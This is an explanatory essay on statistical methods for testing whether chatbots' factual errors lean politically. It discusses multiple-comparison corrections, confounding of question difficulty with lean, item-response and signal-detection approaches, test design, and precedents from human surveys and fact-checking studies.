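Either result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. However, Just Facts tested four chatbots. If all four were equally accurate on both sides and their answers were independent, the chance that at least one would show a "significant" gap is about 19 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. That lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and ChatGPT's gap is not significant at that level. The other chatbots' gaps are not significant even at 0.05, with p-values of 0.08 for Gemini, 0.19 for Claude and 0.20 for Grok.

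This correction can change a study's findings. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked seven commercial models to judge fact-checked claims and varied the job of the person who had supposedly posted each one. Three of the models appeared more lenient toward posters with lower-status jobs, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 still did after the correction.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, and a tester who had planned to study only ChatGPT wouldn't need it. Missing the threshold doesn't show that ChatGPT is equally accurate on both sides. Its error rates differ by 19 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 6 to 33, so the true gap could be small or large.

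### Why difficulty looks like lean

A question's *difficulty* is how likely it is to produce a wrong answer, whatever the answerer's politics. Just Facts may have picked subtle falsehoods from the left, such as one that depends on leaving federal money out of college funding, and cruder ones from the right that newspapers had debunked many times. A chatbot with no political lean would then accept more of the left's falsehoods and appear to lean left.

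Collecting more answers won't solve this problem, and a small model of how errors arise shows why. The model uses odds, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. ChatGPT's 17 wrong and 50 right answers on left-targeted questions make odds of 0.34. The logarithm of the odds is convenient because separate influences on it can be added together:

log-odds of a wrong answer = b − a + sL

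Here b is the difficulty of the question, a is the chatbot's general ability, and L is its lean, positive for left and negative for right. The sign s is +1 for a left-targeted question and −1 for a right-targeted one, so a left lean makes errors more likely on left-targeted questions and less likely on right-targeted ones.

If we add a number k to every chatbot's lean, we can compensate by subtracting k from the difficulty of every left-targeted question and adding k to the difficulty of every right-targeted one. The log-odds are then (b − k) − a + (L + k) = b − a + L for a left-targeted question and (b + k) − a − (L + k) = b − a − L for a right-targeted one, the same as before. Every predicted error rate is unchanged, so we can't tell from the answers which version is true. Adding more targeted questions, chatbots or runs doesn't help. The result also holds if some questions are more politically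 charged than others, so that s takes values other than +1 and −1, because we can then subtract sk from each question's difficulty.

The table applies this to the Just Facts results. It treats all questions of the same kind as equally difficult and gives each chatbot's lean, L, under three assumptions about how the two kinds compare in difficulty.

| Assumption about difficulty | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
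|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally hard | +0.83 | +0.57 | +0.44 | −0.32 |
| Left-targeted questions harder (5.3 times the odds of an error) | 0 | −0.26 | −0.39 | −1.15 |
| Right-targeted questions harder (1.9 times the odds of an error) | +1.15 | +0.90 | +0.76 | 0 |

All three rows fit the error rates exactly. In the first, three chatbots lean left and Grok leans right, which is how Agresti reads the results. In the second, ChatGPT is neutral and the others lean right. In the third, Grok is neutral and the others lean left.

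The rows aren't equally plausible. Multiplying the odds by 5.3 raises an error rate from 6 percent to 25 percent, which is a big difference between the averages of two large sets of questions. The third row requires a much smaller difference. But choosing between the rows takes evidence from outside the scores, such as from reading the questions or testing them on people.

The distance between two chatbots is the same in every row, so ChatGPT is always 1.15 to the left of Grok. Put another way, ChatGPT's odds of an error were 5.3 times as high on left-targeted questions as on right-targeted ones, while Grok's odds were about half as high on left-targeted questions as on right-targeted ones. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 10, and difficulty cancels out because both chatbots answered the same questions. This comparison is the most informative evidence about political lean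 in the Just Facts data. It supports the claim that ChatGPT's errors lean further left than Grok's, but it doesn't show whether either chatbot is biased.

Even so, the estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95 percent interval for the ratio of 1.6 to 63. The usual formula for that interval assumes that the two chatbots' answers are independent, which is unlikely because they answered the same questions and may both miss the hard ones. That overlap would normally make the true interval narrower. But ChatGPT and Grok are the most extreme of six pairs, and choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. The p-value for the pair is about 0.013, above the 0.0083 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for six pairs would set. Just Facts published the answers to each question, so a better analysis could compare the two chatbots on the questions that only one of them got right.

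Difficulty seems to vary with political content. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tested 20 models on economic cause and effect. Closed-source models, which the public can't download, got 74.5 percent of items right when the answer was not ideologically contested and 60.8 percent when it was. On the contested items, they got 72.5 percent right when the correct answer fitted a view that favours government intervention and 64.1 percent when it fitted a pro-market view.

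That second gap could mean that the models lean toward intervention, or that the pro-market truths in the test were harder. The difference between open-source and closed-source models is easier to interpret. Open-source models had a gap of 14.2 points, compared with 8.5 for closed-source ones, and their errors also leaned further toward intervention on a separate measure (7.3 against 2.3). Harder pro-market items could explain why both groups have a gap, but they less naturally explain why one group's gap is so much wider.

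### What exam designers do about unfair questions

People who design exams have worked on a similar problem for decades. A mathematics question about baseball may be harder for recent immigrants than for other students who are equally good at mathematics. This is called differential item functioning. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) defines it as a difference between groups in how people respond to an item when they have the same level of the construct, which in this example is mathematical ability. If one group is worse at mathematics, its members will get more questions wrong, but that alone does not make any question unfair.

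The Mantel-Haenszel method, one of the oldest ways to detect such questions, sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. If immigrants who scored 30 out of 40 miss the baseball question much more often than other students who scored 30, the question should be reviewed. Logistic regression makes a similar comparison with an equation, and can also detect a gap that appears only among strong or weak students.

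Another approach, *item response theory*, estimates the difficulty of questions and the standing of test-takers on one scale. It can give some items more weight than others and check whether families of models respond to an item differently. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) used it to study political ideology in language models.

Applied to an error count, these methods could identify the questions on which Grok does worse than expected from its overall score. They need far more data than one run of four chatbots, but a tester could get it by running each chatbot many times or including dozens of models. Wallin and Huang stress that a flagged item needs inspection but is not necessarily biased. For example, if Just Facts' question about deaths in the vaccine trials were flagged, its ambiguous wording might be the reason.

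These methods cannot find the zero point for lean on their own, because the same algebra applies to them. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions and two groups. After allowing for ability, the first three questions are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If a tester wrongly assumes that the fifth question is the fair one, the second group appears more able by 0.8 and the first three questions appear unfair to it by the same amount, but the predicted answers are the same as under the correct assumption.

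Exam designers avoid this problem by using an *anchor*, a question they already know to be fair. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that, in a standard model of this kind, the shift is the only ambiguity once a test has at least three questions and enough test-takers, and that one known anchor removes it.

An anchor for political lean is harder to find. A neutral question, such as one about the boiling point of mercury, helps to measure a chatbot's general ability, but its s is zero, so the shift doesn't affect it and the tester can't use it to locate zero lean. The tester would need a left-targeted and a right-targeted question known to be equally hard for a neutral answerer. A chatbot known to be neutral would also work, but the tester would need another way to measure lean to identify one.

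Another approach is to assume that most items are fair. In Wallin and Huang's example, setting the middle of the five effects to zero gives the correct values, because three of the five questions are fair. A tester could likewise assume that the typical chatbot is neutral. With the Just Facts results, this puts Gemini and Claude close to zero, ChatGPT slightly to the left (+0.33) and Grok well to the right (−0.83). But if most chatbots share a left-wing lean, as many of their critics believe, a tester who made this assumption would count that lean as neutral.

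AlDahoul and Zaki avoided the problem by keeping the claim the same. For example, they had models judge a PolitiFact claim about Connecticut's slot machines with the poster described as a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a company vice-president. The claim's difficulty can't explain a difference between those judgments. In part of the study they also varied the poster's party, but only on politically neutral claims, to separate the effect of party from that of content. This is a strong design for testing whether a model treats posters unequally, but a model that treats Democrats and Republicans equally could still have learned more falsehoods from one side.

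### When an error can go only one way

If you answered Just Facts' question about college funding by tossing a coin, you would give a falsehood that favours the left half the time and never one that favours the right. The only wrong answer to the question about school spending favours the right. The hunger question has two wrong options, both too high. In each case, the answer options determined which side an error would favour before any chatbot saw the question, so the chatbots' answers determined only how often errors occurred.

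The number of options per question also affects the count. Someone guessing at random gets half of two-option questions wrong and two-thirds of three-option questions. If most questions whose wrong answers count as left had three options, and most whose wrong answers count as right had two, a guesser would appear to lean left. Guessing is unlikely to explain many answers from chatbots that got over 80 percent right, but it could matter for the hardest questions, where the errors are.

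A question that asks for a number allows errors in both directions. The tester can then calculate a *signed error*, which records how far off the answer was and which side the mistake favours:

signed error = s × ln(answer ÷ truth)

In this formula, s is +1 if an overestimate favours the left and −1 if it favours the right, and ln is the natural logarithm. On the hunger question, where the true figure is 0.19 percent, an answer twice as high scores +0.69 and one half as high scores −0.69. An answer of 5 percent scores +3.27 and one of 10 percent scores +3.96, whereas the multiple-choice version counts both as the same mistake.

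Signed errors have a natural zero, because an exactly correct answer scores zero however hard the question is. If a chatbot has no lean but knows little, its answers should scatter on both sides of the truth, so harder questions spread the scores out without necessarily shifting their average. This is a big advantage over counting wrong answers, where harder questions always produce more errors for the targeted side.

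The average can still mislead if the test includes only figures that one side exaggerates. People tend to overestimate small percentages, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. On the hunger question, that error would look like a lean to the left. A tester can balance it with small percentages that the right has an interest in exaggerating, such as the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. The two errors would then have opposite signs and tend to cancel out.

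*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to label news articles as left, centre or right, then used a binomial test to check whether the mistakes went more often in one direction. Some errors leaned right on articles about elections and left on articles about race and racism. The balance of errors depends partly on the mix of articles, because a model can misplace a centrist article in either direction but a left-wing article only to the right. The direction of the errors is also hard to interpret as a sign of the model's own politics. A left-wing reader might call a centrist article right-wing, so labels that are too far right could indicate a lean to the left.

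In open-ended answers, a chatbot can make up material that favours either side. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) had models answer questions based on news articles and examined their hallucinations, or invented content. The models hallucinated only somewhat more often when the source leaned left. The invented content leaned left even when the source leaned right. A developer could therefore make hallucinations rarer without changing which side they favour. The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide the political direction of each invented statement, with no targeted falsehood to go by.

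### Ignorance and thresholds

A chatbot that accepts a false claim popular on the left may not know the facts. Or it may tell true claims from false ones equally well on both sides, but accept claims that favor the left on weaker evidence. The second explanation is much closer to what people mean by political bias. Psychologists distinguish the two with *signal detection theory*, which was first used to study how well people detect faint signals in noise.

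To use it, a tester shows the chatbot both true and false claims and asks whether each is true. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims it accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims it accepts. Two formulas then give separate scores for sensitivity and threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 30 percent becomes −0.52. *Sensitivity*, d′, is high when the chatbot accepts many true claims and few false ones. The *response threshold*, c, is how true a claim has to seem before the chatbot accepts it. The chatbot says "true" readily if c is negative and is sceptical if c is positive.

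The table compares two imaginary chatbots. Each judges 100 true and 100 false claims that suit the left, and the same number of each that suit the right.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True left-friendly claims accepted | 90% | 70% |
| False left-friendly claims accepted | 30% | 30% |
| True right-friendly claims accepted | 80% | 85% |
| False right-friendly claims accepted | 15% | 15% |
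| Sensitivity (d′), left-friendly claims | 1.81 | 1.05 |
| Sensitivity (d′), right-friendly claims | 1.88 | 2.07 |
| Threshold (c), left-friendly claims | −0.38 | 0 |
| Threshold (c), right-friendly claims | 0.10 | 0 |
| All errors that favour the left | 50 | 45 |
| All errors that favour the right | 25 | 45 |

Both chatbots accept twice as many false left-friendly claims as false right-friendly ones, so a test that used only false claims would give them the same score. Chatbot A distinguishes true from false almost equally well on both sides but has a lower threshold for accepting left-friendly claims. Chatbot B has the same threshold for both sides but has much less information about the subjects of the left-friendly claims, so it accepts more of the false ones and rejects more of the true ones. Rejecting a true left-friendly claim favours the right, so Chatbot B's errors favour the two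 sides equally.

Several of the tests of political falsehoods cannot make this distinction. The one that used 20 untrue statements by Trump included no true ones, so a model that rejected everything would have got full marks. Just Facts' two-option questions can't make it either, because a chatbot that says college funding has decreased accepts a falsehood from the left and rejects a truth that suits the right in the same answer.

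The German study has a similar gap. GPT-4o readily rejects falsehoods about the AfD, which looks like a high threshold for accepting claims about that party. But Lachenmaier and colleagues asked no loaded questions with true premises, which would have shown whether GPT-4o also rejects accurate statements about the party.

The best evidence that this distinction matters comes from studies of people. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which Americans rated real and fake headlines that favoured one party or the other. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran the experiments, had found that people who did well on a test of analytical thinking were better at identifying fake news, whichever party it favoured, and had concluded that people fall for fake news more through lazy thinking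 than through partisan bias.

The reanalysis found evidence for both explanations. Analytical thinkers had higher sensitivity, as Pennycook and Rand had said. But people also had a higher threshold for accepting headlines that went against their politics, so they were more likely to call those headlines fake whether or not they were fake. Analytical thinking did not reduce this difference. The original analysis missed it because it treated the two explanations as rivals, when one concerns sensitivity and the other the threshold.

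A chatbot's general tendency to doubt claims is separate from its political lean. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish three factors in how people judge information: their ability to tell true from false, their overall threshold for accepting a claim as true, and a "myside" bias toward information that fits their views. For chatbots, the equivalent of the third factor is the difference between the thresholds for left-friendly and right-friendly claims. A developer who makes a chatbot more cautious may raise both thresholds equally. The chatbot will then repeat fewer falsehoods and reject more truths, with no change in its lean.

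Signal detection doesn't solve the difficulty problem, because a low estimated threshold, c, can have more than one cause. Batailler and colleagues make this point about repeated headlines. Having seen a headline before could make people readier to accept it, or it could make the headline seem truer without changing their threshold, and c would be the same either way. Similarly, if left-friendly claims are more common in a model's training text, the model may rate them as more plausible whether they are true or false. Its errors would lean left, but the tester couldn't tell whether the model applies a lower threshold to such claims or was just trained on more of them.

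The formulas also assume that apparent truth varies as much among true claims as among false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that a similar assumption fails for language models. The study used 168,000 trials of factual questions and measured three small models' confidence by the probability each gave to its own answer. The z-ROC slope, which would be 1 if confidence varied equally for right and wrong answers, was below 1 in all 42 conditions. When the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold can change d′ even though the model is no better or worse at telling true from false. The remedy is to collect confidence ratings as well as true-or-false answers and fit a version of the theory that allows for different spreads. Cacioli measured models' confidence in their own answers, so the result may not carry over exactly to claims written by others.

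Cacioli also changed the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, and this affected both the measure of sensitivity and the threshold. Two chatbots with different default temperatures could therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to politics. Companies don't always let app users see or change this setting, so testers have more control through the programming interfaces that some companies provide.

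### A better test

A better error count would use pairs of questions that are as alike as possible except for the side they affect. For example, a tester could ask for the average US unemployment rate for each of several years under Democratic presidents and several under Republican ones. The figures come from the same official series, and a chatbot can guess too high or too low. An underestimate generally makes the party that held the White House look better, so the size and direction of the errors would show whether they favor one party. The years should be about equally recent and equally newsworthy, since the rate during a recession may be easier to recall.

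Many important political falsehoods don't fit a template like this. For those, the tester can try the questions on equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and match left-targeted with right-targeted questions that were about equally hard for the whole group. This fixes the zero point by defining neutrality as the middle of the American electorate. That is a reasonable choice for an American test, but the tester should state that it is a political one.

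To separate ignorance from a difference in thresholds, the test should also include true-or-false claims, split equally between those that suit the left and those that suit the right, with half of each group true and half false. True claims that one side dislikes are especially useful, because a chatbot biased towards that side should tend to reject them. Multiple-choice questions should have as many options that favour the left as the right, including, where possible, a wrong option for each side.

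All this takes many more than 100 questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of right-targeted questions wrong and 20 percent of left-targeted ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 0.05 significance level, a tester needs about 200 questions on each side. With a Bonferroni correction for four chatbots, the number rises to about 280 on each side.

Asking a chatbot 100 questions 20 times each produces 2,000 answers, which help show how much its answers vary by chance. But repeated runs can't replace more questions, because the answers still cover only 100 facts. The analysis should therefore treat the question, rather than the answer, as the unit. Each question should also have its own conversation, because earlier answers might influence later ones if the chatbot gets all 100 questions in one file.

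The tester should check that the test can detect a lean when there is one. AlDahoul and Zaki did something similar by including posters who had made two earlier false posts. They would not have relied on a model's other results if it didn't doubt those posters more. For a political error count, the tester could instruct the same chatbot to answer once as a committed Democrat and once as a committed Republican. If the two scores hardly differed, the test would be of little use for detecting weaker leans.

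Someone who didn't write the questions should label the wrong answers as left or right. Several Democrats and several Republicans could read each wrong answer and say which party would benefit if people believed it. They should do this before the chatbots take the test, and without seeing each other's labels. If the chatbots then give new kinds of wrong answers, the raters should label those without knowing which chatbot gave them.

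There is good reason to use raters from both parties, since raters from one party would probably miss some of the same bias. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, asked 214 Americans to mark the biased words in short news statements. Both liberals and conservatives were less sensitive to biased wording, as measured by d′, when a statement matched their own politics. Even the three researchers who prepared the study's answer key, who were experienced in this work, reached an agreement of only 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as Cohen's kappa.

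Deciding which party a factual error favours should be easier than marking biased words, but raters will inevitably disagree about some errors. They might split over the vaccine question, or decide that an exaggerated figure for child hunger benefits neither party. The tester can keep such questions in the overall accuracy score and leave them out of the count by side.

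## Evidence from human surveys and fact-checking

Researchers were sorting people's wrong answers into left and right long before chatbots existed. Unlike chatbots, people can state their own politics, which helps test the method. If errors reflect a political lean, self-described progressives and conservatives should get different questions wrong.

### The economic enlightenment surveys

The closest precedent for the Just Facts test is a pair of American surveys about economics. *Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology, and Other Variables* (Buturovic and Klein, 2010) scored the answers that 4,835 adults gave to eight questions in a December 2008 Zogby International poll. Each question was a statement, such as "Rent control leads to housing shortages". Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or say they weren't sure. Buturovic and Klein chose an "unenlightened"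 answer for each statement, which for rent control was to disagree.

The left did far worse. The Washington Examiner printed the averages from an op-ed by Klein:

| Group | Average wrong answers out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Progressive or very liberal | 5.26 |
| Liberal | 4.69 |
| Moderate | 3.67 |
| Conservative | 1.67 |
| Libertarian | 1.38 |
| Very conservative | 1.30 |

Angry Bear's *Progressive's views on supply restrictions* (2010) reports that 67 percent of self-described progressives denied that restrictions on housing development make housing less affordable, and 79 percent denied that rent control leads to shortages. Guessing at random between "agree" and "disagree" would produce an average of four errors over the eight questions. Progressives made more than that, so a simple lack of knowledge doesn't explain their score, and something was drawing them to the wrong answers.

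Buturovic and Klein admitted that their questions sometimes challenged left-wing views and never specifically challenged conservative or libertarian ones. Klein thought this had probably exaggerated the result. He still found it telling because, as he explains in *I Was Wrong, and So Are You* (Klein, 2011), a later essay in The Atlantic, the left also did worst on the statements about professional licensing, living standards, monopoly and free trade, which did not seem to fit a partisan debate. Buturovic also found that respondents had trouble placing some of the statements on an ideological scale, or didn't see them as ideological at all. This is a reason for concern about relying on raters to decide which side an error favours, because a question can look neutral to most readers and still split them by party.

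Critics expected conservatives to do badly on other subjects. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ideology and Economic Ignorance* (2010) suggested that more conservatives than liberals would deny that the war on drugs creates black markets, or would think that immigrants and natives compete for a fixed number of jobs. Buturovic and Klein covered both drugs and immigration in a second survey in December 2010. It repeated the original eight questions and added nine that challenged conservative or libertarian positions, including one on whether making abortion illegal would increase the number of black-market abortions. Econ Journal Watch's *New Buturovic-Klein Survey on Economic Enlightenment, Results Coming May 2011* lists all 17.

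*Economic Enlightenment Revisited* (Buturovic and Klein, 2011) eliminated the earlier evidence that the left did worse. It reported that every group did poorly, and that each tended to do relatively poorly on questions that challenged its own positions. More than 40 percent of conservatives and more than 30 percent of libertarians disagreed that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, compared with 4 percent of progressives. On the nine new questions together, the left did much better than conservatives and libertarians. Klein retracted the conclusions of his Wall Street Journal op-ed, but the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the retraction appeared in The Atlantic instead.

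The overall tie is no more meaningful than the original gap. The test had eight questions that mostly challenged the left and nine that challenged the right, and adding ten more like the first eight would probably make the left score lower again. The differences on individual questions are better evidence. Everyone answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain why conservatives missed the dollar question at least ten times as often as progressives. Cronbach and Meehl recommended testing groups expected to differ, and these groups differed in the expected direction.

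As with the chatbots, comparing groups doesn't show who is neutral. In the first survey, the average moderate made 3.67 errors, and hardly any of those errors could have favoured the right. A tester who counted errors by side without knowing the respondents' politics would have classed these moderates as left-leaning.

### Ambiguous questions and lucky answers

Econ Journal Watch invited eleven critics of the first survey to write up their objections, and four did. One of them, the economist Roderick Hill, argued in *The Unenlightening “Economic Enlightenment in Relation to College-going, Ideology and Other Variables”* (2010) that only two of the eight statements tested factual knowledge. These covered living standards and whether the company with the largest market share is a monopoly. He argued that the other six required analysis, and that different economic models can give different answers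 to them.

For example, the survey marked people wrong if they disagreed that "minimum wage laws raise unemployment". Hill replied that employers often have the power to hold wages down, and that even introductory textbooks acknowledged the evidence on jobs was unclear. "Somewhat disagree" was therefore a defensible answer. Buturovic and Klein had defended their answer key by imagining a minimum wage of $20, which they thought would put many people out of work. But they had also told readers to take each statement as a claim about what generally happens, and the United States had no minimum wage that high.

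The free trade statement was ambiguous in another way. The survey counted it as wrong to agree that free trade leads to unemployment, although free trade does put some people out of work in industries that compete with imports. Buturovic and Klein meant that it doesn't raise unemployment overall, but the statement left out "overall". Another statement was that Third World workers at American companies overseas "are being exploited". That depends on how one defines exploitation, so knowing more economics wouldn't settle it.

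The second survey had similar problems. Many economists hold that nobody can compare how much a dollar means to two different people, so a respondent might disagree with the dollar statement because of something learned in an economics course. Two answer keys also conflict on the statement that gun-control laws fail to reduce people's access to guns. Before the results came out, Econ Journal Watch listed "disagree" as the wrong answer. Klein's essay treats "agree" as wrong and cites the 78 percent of libertarians who chose it as an example of their poor performance. Under the earlier key, that 78 percent would have been correct. The earlier key probably contains a slip, because only Klein's version challenges conservatives and libertarians.

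Hill also showed that people who know no economics could have produced the original result by assuming that policies they like have good effects and policies they dislike have bad ones. A libertarian who dislikes rent control would agree that it causes shortages and be marked correct, while a progressive who likes it would disagree and be marked wrong. Seven of the eight statements work this way.

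In *Identification Problems in Economic Enlightenment Surveys*, Kuehn (2010) argued more generally that whether people answer correctly can depend on how much economics they know, how inclined they are to answer factual questions with their values, and whether those values happen to match the answer key. The survey could not separate these causes. Before the second survey, Kuehn warned that adding questions to challenge conservatives wouldn't separate them either.

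These were serious objections to a test of economic knowledge, but a test for ideological bias is meant to detect the influence of values. If a chatbot knew nothing about rent control and answered based on the policies it favoured, its errors would be excellent evidence of its politics. But its correct answers would also come from its politics, so they wouldn't show that it knew the facts.

### Wrong answers that people don't believe

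Survey respondents may also give wrong answers on purpose. In *partisan cheerleading*, they choose the answer that makes their own party look good, whether or not they believe it. The political scientist John Bullock and colleagues tested for this in 2015 by offering Americans small payments for correct answers to questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually differ. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between the parties, especially when respondents were also paid for admitting they didn't know. Many unpaid respondents had therefore been supporting their party or guessing in its favour rather than stating a firm belief.

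In WNYC Studios' *Everyone rejects inconvenient facts*, Klein gave a similar explanation for the dollar question. People who oppose the welfare state make their position harder to defend if they admit that a dollar means more to the poor. But cheerleading may have little effect in some surveys. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, accept that some of their respondents may have answered strategically, but cite later evidence that this has little influence on studies like theirs.

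A chatbot with no party loyalty may still repeat a figure that flatters one party, because it learned from text by partisans who only half believed the figure themselves. A tester can't pay a chatbot to be accurate, so the nearest equivalent would be to ask each question twice in separate conversations, once plainly and once with an instruction that only accuracy matters and that "I don't know" is acceptable. If an error reliably disappears with the instruction, the model could produce the right answer, and ignorance was probably not the cause.

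### When most falsehoods favour one side

Garrett and Bond wanted to know how well Americans judge the political claims they are likely to come across, so they chose claims by popularity. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they took the 5,000 news stories with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter and picked ten true and ten false ones. A panel that started with 1,204 Americans judged 240 short statements of the stories' main claims. Five Democrats and five Republicans rated how each statement, if true, would affect the two parties.

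Of the true statements, 65.0 percent favoured the left and 10.0 percent favoured the right. Of the false ones, 23.3 percent favoured the left and 45.8 percent favoured the right.

Those proportions can make equally biased people score very differently. A left-winger who knows nothing about the news might accept every claim that favours the left, reject every claim that favours the right, and toss a coin for the rest. On these 240 statements, that person would get about 69 percent right, while an equally uninformed right-winger with the opposite bias would get about 31 percent. The same imbalance could affect a model, since training it to prefer true statements like these would also train it to prefer statements that favour the left.

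The survey found that liberals were better than conservatives at telling true claims from false ones. Strong conservatives' sensitivity to the difference was closer to guessing than to that of strong liberals. Conservatives were also more inclined to call any claim true. Ohio State News' *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) gives two examples. The first was a true claim that government investigators had found extreme overcrowding and health risks at migrant facilities in Texas; 54 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans called it "definitely true". The second was a false claim that Hillary Clinton, as Secretary of State, had sold a fifth of America's uranium to Russia in exchange for donations; 41 percent of Republicans and 2 percent of Democrats called it "definitely true".

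The mix of claims explained part of the difference. Garrett and Bond measured sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated that an average person would score 0.63 if 10 percent of the true claims favoured their party and 0.77 if 90 percent did. Conservatives still did worse after Garrett and Bond adjusted for the mix, but the two say they can't tell from their data whether conservatives are more biased. They suspect that falsehoods promoted by Trump, then president, partly caused the mix, so it may be different in other years.

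Experiments that use the same information for both sides find more similar levels of bias on the left and right. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, in which people judged otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Ditto (2019) wrote in a reply to critics that people found information more convincing when it suited their side, and that this tendency was no stronger on the left or the right. Ditto also wrote that the debate over whether the two sides are equally biased isn't settled. These experiments show how people treat information but don't measure which information reaches them.

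In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (2023), the political scientist Bernhard Clemm von Hohenberg showed how much the result depends on the choice of news items. He drew 40 items at random from 775,282 Google News articles and another 40 from 710 fact-checks, leaving out unsuitable ones such as opinion pieces. Each of 1,393 Americans rated eight items. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true from false, but liberals were more influenced by whether an item suited their politics. Both differences tended to disappear when he rebalanced the items so that equal numbers suited each side.

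Even a balanced set of items can give an unstable result. In an earlier experiment with 24 headlines, Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling real news from fake. Clemm von Hohenberg reran the analysis 500 times, each time leaving out eight headlines at random while keeping the set balanced. Clinton supporters were significantly better in only 49.2 percent of the runs. The participants and their answers stayed the same, so the choice of headlines alone changed the study's conclusion in about half the runs. Anyone who has a chatbot's answer to each question could run the same check on its error count.

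### Unequal behaviour or unequal scrutiny

Testers often take political falsehoods from fact-checkers, who have often given Republicans worse ratings than Democrats. Republicans may make more false claims, or fact-checkers may look harder for falsehoods from Republicans. If fact-checkers look harder at one party, a test based on their work will have the same imbalance.

Smart Politics (2011), a blog hosted by the University of Minnesota, argued that PolitiFact's ratings could reflect how it picks statements. PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair, had said in 2009 that its staff check things they are curious about and statements they think are wrong. We can't use a collection made this way to estimate how often each party's politicians tell the truth, because it leaves out most statements that sounded right.

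Creators' *When 'Fact-Checkers' Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, a column by a critic of PolitiFact, counted 68 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact said it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress at the time, so the count fits both PolitiFact's explanation and the critic's.

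*Fact checks focus on famous politicians not partisans*, a study in PNAS Nexus, counted how often fact-checkers checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. They checked more prominent members more often, but did not check Republicans more often than Democrats. This is good evidence that fact-checkers don't single out Republicans in Congress. The study doesn't cover presidents, and PolitiFact has published 1,124 checks of Trump alone, by the Creators column's count. Fact-checkers could also check both parties equally often but choose more doubtful statements from one of them.

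Sorting falsehoods by the politician they mention can mislead here too. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked since 2008. The false statements were 88.1 percent more likely than the true ones to mention a Democrat and 26.5 percent less likely to mention a Republican. But a falsehood that mentions a Democrat is often an attack. For example, the false claim that John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, rigged polls is in the collection, and it favours the right.

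In X's Community Notes program, users rather than professional fact-checkers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60 percent of the notes were on posts by Republicans and 40 percent on posts by Democrats. Of the notes on Republicans' posts, 10.41 percent were rated helpful, compared with 6.78 percent of those on Democrats' posts. Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many of the posts with helpful notes as Democrats.

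That ratio arises because users wrote 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Unequal scrutiny could explain the difference in the number of notes, for example if more Democrats than Republicans look for posts to flag, but it is a poor explanation for the difference in success. If users had flagged Republicans' posts on weaker grounds, we would expect raters from both sides to approve a smaller share of those notes, but they approved a larger share.

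Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply post more on X. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans. The difference in success also remained after they adjusted for the post's topic and its author's follower count. However, most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. If notes on Republicans' posts attract more raters, more of them could succeed without being more accurate.

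Researchers can also look for bias in fact-checkers by comparing their judgments with those of ordinary people from both parties. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* used PolitiFact's verdicts to score the accuracy of politicians and other public figures. Users who followed the less accurate figures shared news from lower-quality outlets, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of laypeople judged the outlets. This is hard to explain if PolitiFact's verdicts reflect only its staff's politics, though it doesn't rule out some bias.

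### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

X users can ask a chatbot whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 of these requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

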